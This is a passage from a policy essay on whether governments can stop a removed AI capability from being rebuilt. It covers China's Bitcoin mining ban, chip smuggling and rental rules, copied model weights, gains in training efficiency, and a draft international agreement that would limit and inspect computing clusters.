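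Cambridge estimated China's share of Bitcoin mining at about 46% in April 2021 and zero in July. *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, put it back at 21% by the turn of the year. The ban doesn't explain the whole decline. China's share had been about 75% in September 2019, and *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs 2021) reported that it was already falling sharply before the crackdown.

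The zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge gets its locations from mining pools, whose members combine their machines and share the income, and a miner who connects through a foreign proxy server appears to be abroad. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners seem to have used such proxies until they thought it was safe to connect directly. Some of the apparent recovery was therefore mining that had never stopped. The 21% could be wrong too, since some miners may still have been hiding their locations and the pools that share data may not be typical.

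A different source, Hashrate Index, put China's share at 14% in October 2025, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Because the two figures come from different sources, it's unclear whether the share fell after early 2022. But the whole network had grown about fivefold since then, so Chinese miners were probably doing roughly three times as much computing, even though the ban was still in force after four years.

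Other miners took their machines abroad. The United States had about 38% of the mining network by early 2022, and Kazakhstan had 13%. This move abroad may have suited a Chinese government worried about its own electricity supply and financial system, but it would not suit a government worried about network attacks, which can be launched as easily from another country as from its own.

Mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so an owner can hide a few in each of many buildings. Copies of an AI model can be run in much the same way, but training a large model normally requires fast links between thousands of chips. The ban is therefore better evidence about hidden inference than about hidden training. Miners also have to contact a public network to get paid, which is how Cambridge could count them. A secret AI cluster makes no such contact, so a government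 that wrongly believed it had eliminated all of them might never find out.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The United States has tried for years to keep advanced accelerators out of China, but the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was a major Nvidia customer, suggests how slowly it can act even against a company it already suspects. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

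The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed. Suppliers need a licence to send US-controlled goods to a listed company, and officials usually refuse. By then, senators and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly complained about the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a criminal investigation is under way. The case shows a weakness in enforcement, but there is no reliable count of diverted chips.

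Experts also disagree about what the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them come from Taiwan and Commerce left out a designation that extends such bans to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced accelerators, which is also Commerce's position. Even on Commerce's reading, the listing stops future purchases but doesn't recover chips that have already moved, and the people behind a listed company can set up another one.

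Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could rent them in a data center abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. An American developer whose cluster the government had closed could try to do the same. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department's interim rule has required a licence to supply chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows it will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already installed if their use changes. Existing arrangements have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which arrangements qualify for this extra time.

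The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts to about 750 H100s. At half their rated speed in the low-precision arithmetic that developers now often use, 750 H100s could in about three months perform as many operations as Epoch estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5. They could also fill more than 90 servers, each running a compressed copy of a large model. The rule therefore restricts the biggest training runs but still lets a company train a strong model or run a great many agents.

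A data center operator must also know who its customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters must keep records of a foreign data center's checks on who owns its customers and treat missing information as a warning sign. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the customers are, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the shipments are reported every month. These checks would have made a company like Megaspeed harder to overlook if someone had read the records.

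### Chip controls in the defense bill

Congress was preparing to go further in its annual defense bill. The Senate's version contained three measures on chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed agreed on 3 December to include them in the final package. Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the bill, so the controls were likely but not yet law.

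- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban, so the duration depends on the final text.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
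- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and, if talks failed, apply American controls to their companies.

The Match Act matters most for whether a country can rebuild a removed capability, because a country that can make its own accelerators doesn't need to smuggle them. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column against the measures, states that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. It gives no source for these figures, which count chips without measuring how powerful they were. The columnist voted in Congress for the strict export rules that the US imposed on satellites in 1998, and now thinks they backfired because foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts. He expects chip controls to backfire in the same way.

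The satellite example supports the concern that controls on sales give customers who can't buy a reason to build their own. But China would probably want its own chips whatever the United States did, and restricting chipmaking equipment slows that effort, which restricting finished chips can't do. American policy has also been inconsistent. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell in China.

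### Copies of the weights

A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. An employee, a customer with a private licence or a thief could therefore keep a copy of the whole model while inspectors dismantled the cluster, then run it on a rented server once it was safe to do so.

Governments have few tools to keep a removed capability from returning. The Biden administration wrote a control on exporting the weights of some advanced closed models, but the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce it, and the interim rule on overseas rental removed it. Officials can still prosecute theft and ask hosting sites to take down files that match a known model. However, a small change to the weights would defeat a simple match, and people can share weights on a drive without using a hosting site.

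A surviving copy of the model doesn't degrade, but it may become less dangerous because defenders with newer models may have repaired many of the software flaws it can find. Hospitals and small utilities often run old software for years, so the copy could remain useful against the organizations least able to cope. Recovering a copy is also much faster than training a replacement. Even if no copy survives, an open-weight model may reach the same capability within months.

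### How long before a smaller cluster is enough

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes an amount of computing C today, and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years the requirement is C / g^t. A cluster k times smaller can then do the job in the same time once g^t equals k, which gives:

t = ln k / ln g

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement, uses g = 3, meaning that methods improve by a factor of 3 each year. The figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. At that rate, a cluster a tenth of the size is enough after about 2.1 years (2.30 / 1.10). At a factor of 6 each year, it would take about 1.3 years.

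| How much smaller the cluster is | g = 1.8 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The range in the table is realistic. Ho's study gave a 95% confidence interval equivalent to about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so 6 is slightly above its upper end. But the data stopped in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. The study also measured how well models predict text, and skill at breaking into networks may improve at a different rate. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress at once.

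Faster chips would shorten these times if the limit were on the number of chips rather than on computing power. If methods improve threefold a year and chips get a third faster each year, a tenth as many chips would be enough after about 1.7 years.

The formula assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on access to large clusters, but they might in two ways. Researchers may need large experiments to discover which methods work, in which case closing the clusters would lower g. Some methods may also save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and others found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. Both effects would give a government more time than the table shows. But if only one country closes its clusters, researchers elsewhere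 will keep experimenting on theirs, and anyone can use the methods they publish.

### A draft agreement to limit clusters worldwide

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, a much larger aim than removing one company's model, but it is useful here because its rules against rebuilding are unusually detailed. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the draft.

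The agreement would start with the United States and China and then try to include everyone else. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. Developers could modify existing models using at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

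Consolidation would require any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register every chip in them, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Private companies could keep their data centers and chips. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building, but could keep using it remotely, much as cloud customers do. This would save a government much of the cost of confiscation, although an owner who had to move could still ask for compensation.

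**Inspection.** Inspectors would stay on site, with cameras and with meters for power and network traffic. They could ask for a list of the jobs a cluster had run and repeat some of them to check the list. Connecting the chips with slow cables would be a simple way to limit training, because current training methods require much faster links than inference. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

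**Dismantling.** The draft would forbid anyone to destroy chips without oversight, because a state that could scrap chips in private could also claim to have scrapped chips it had hidden. Broken and surplus chips would therefore count as working until inspectors had watched their destruction and issued a certificate, and owners couldn't resell the parts.

Syria's chemical weapons program shows that such certificates can reliably establish that declared chemicals were destroyed, but not that everything was declared. In 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed under international supervision. In 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

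Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would give the world more warning of a violation than monitoring would. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one that kept its monitored chips could expel the inspectors and start training almost at once. They still prefer monitoring, because it preserves the benefits of existing AI and because they think governments would act quickly against a violator. That expectation of quick action seems optimistic when the violator is a nuclear power.

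### Hidden sites

The paper acknowledges that small clusters are hard to find. The table lists the paper's estimates alongside the time each site would need for a training run, extrapolated from the paper's calculation for 16 chips running at half their rated speed.

| H100s at the site | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 28 hours |
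| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 | Becoming quite difficult | 4 months | 3 years |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 20 years |

A secret site with 1,000 chips, which inspectors might miss, could reach the banned level in less than two weeks. The limit is low partly to leave a margin for this, since models trained with 10^24 FLOP and 2025 methods were expected to be fairly safe. A tenfold gain in efficiency would remove that margin, because each site could then match today's 10^25 FLOP models in the time shown for 10^24. The 100-chip site would need four months instead of three years.

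For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That might work for large laboratories, but a short paper can be enough to describe a good idea, and enforcing the restriction would mean policing what scientists publish and teach. The formula does show why the draft treats the restriction as necessary, since if g stays at 3, inspectors have to look for clusters a third as large every year.

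The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would approve them by consensus. Taken literally, this would let either country veto an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its spies and satellites.

### Training spread over many places

A developer might avoid the 16-chip limit by dividing a training run among many small sites. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft's monitoring threshold but well below the level it bans. At the speeds in the table, 20 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year if coordination didn't slow them down. The chips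 would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices.

The legal definition covers training spread across several sites, because chips "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster wherever they are. The draft also bans research into such training methods. Its memory limit also creates a practical obstacle. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a site that holds the entire model can train one with at most about 80 billion parameters. Developers can split a larger model between sites, but the sites must then exchange data constantly over slow connections.

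These rules make scattered training illegal and inconvenient, but it would still be hard to detect, because each site would look like a small company's server room and exchange ordinary encrypted traffic with the others. Investigators would have a better chance of noticing someone buying 320 accelerators through several companies, which is a reason to register sales of single chips. The rules leave this out because few loose chips are expected to remain once governments have registered all the clusters.

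### States that don't join

Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This could work for a while, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. A country that wanted AI would have a strong reason to join. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless the members banned that too.

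One proposal for an international agreement to limit AI development estimates that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped together but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that refused to join, and could then disrupt its AI projects. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left. The proposal treats even one such failure as unacceptable for superintelligence, so it allows for forceful action. An attack on a foreign data center could start a war, and members would have incomplete evidence of what the data center was doing when they decided whether to attack.

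For a state worried about network attacks, the draft's largest gap is its treatment of models that already exist. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, enough for two servers that can each run a compressed copy of a large model. It also doesn't try to recall open-weight models, which it treats as infeasible. The draft justifies this partly on the grounds that the models of August 2025 didn't seem dangerous enough to need controls on inference, but it warns that later models might. A year later, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. An agreement drafted now would also have to cover running such models, which, according to the draft, would probably require more invasive inspection than a limit on training.
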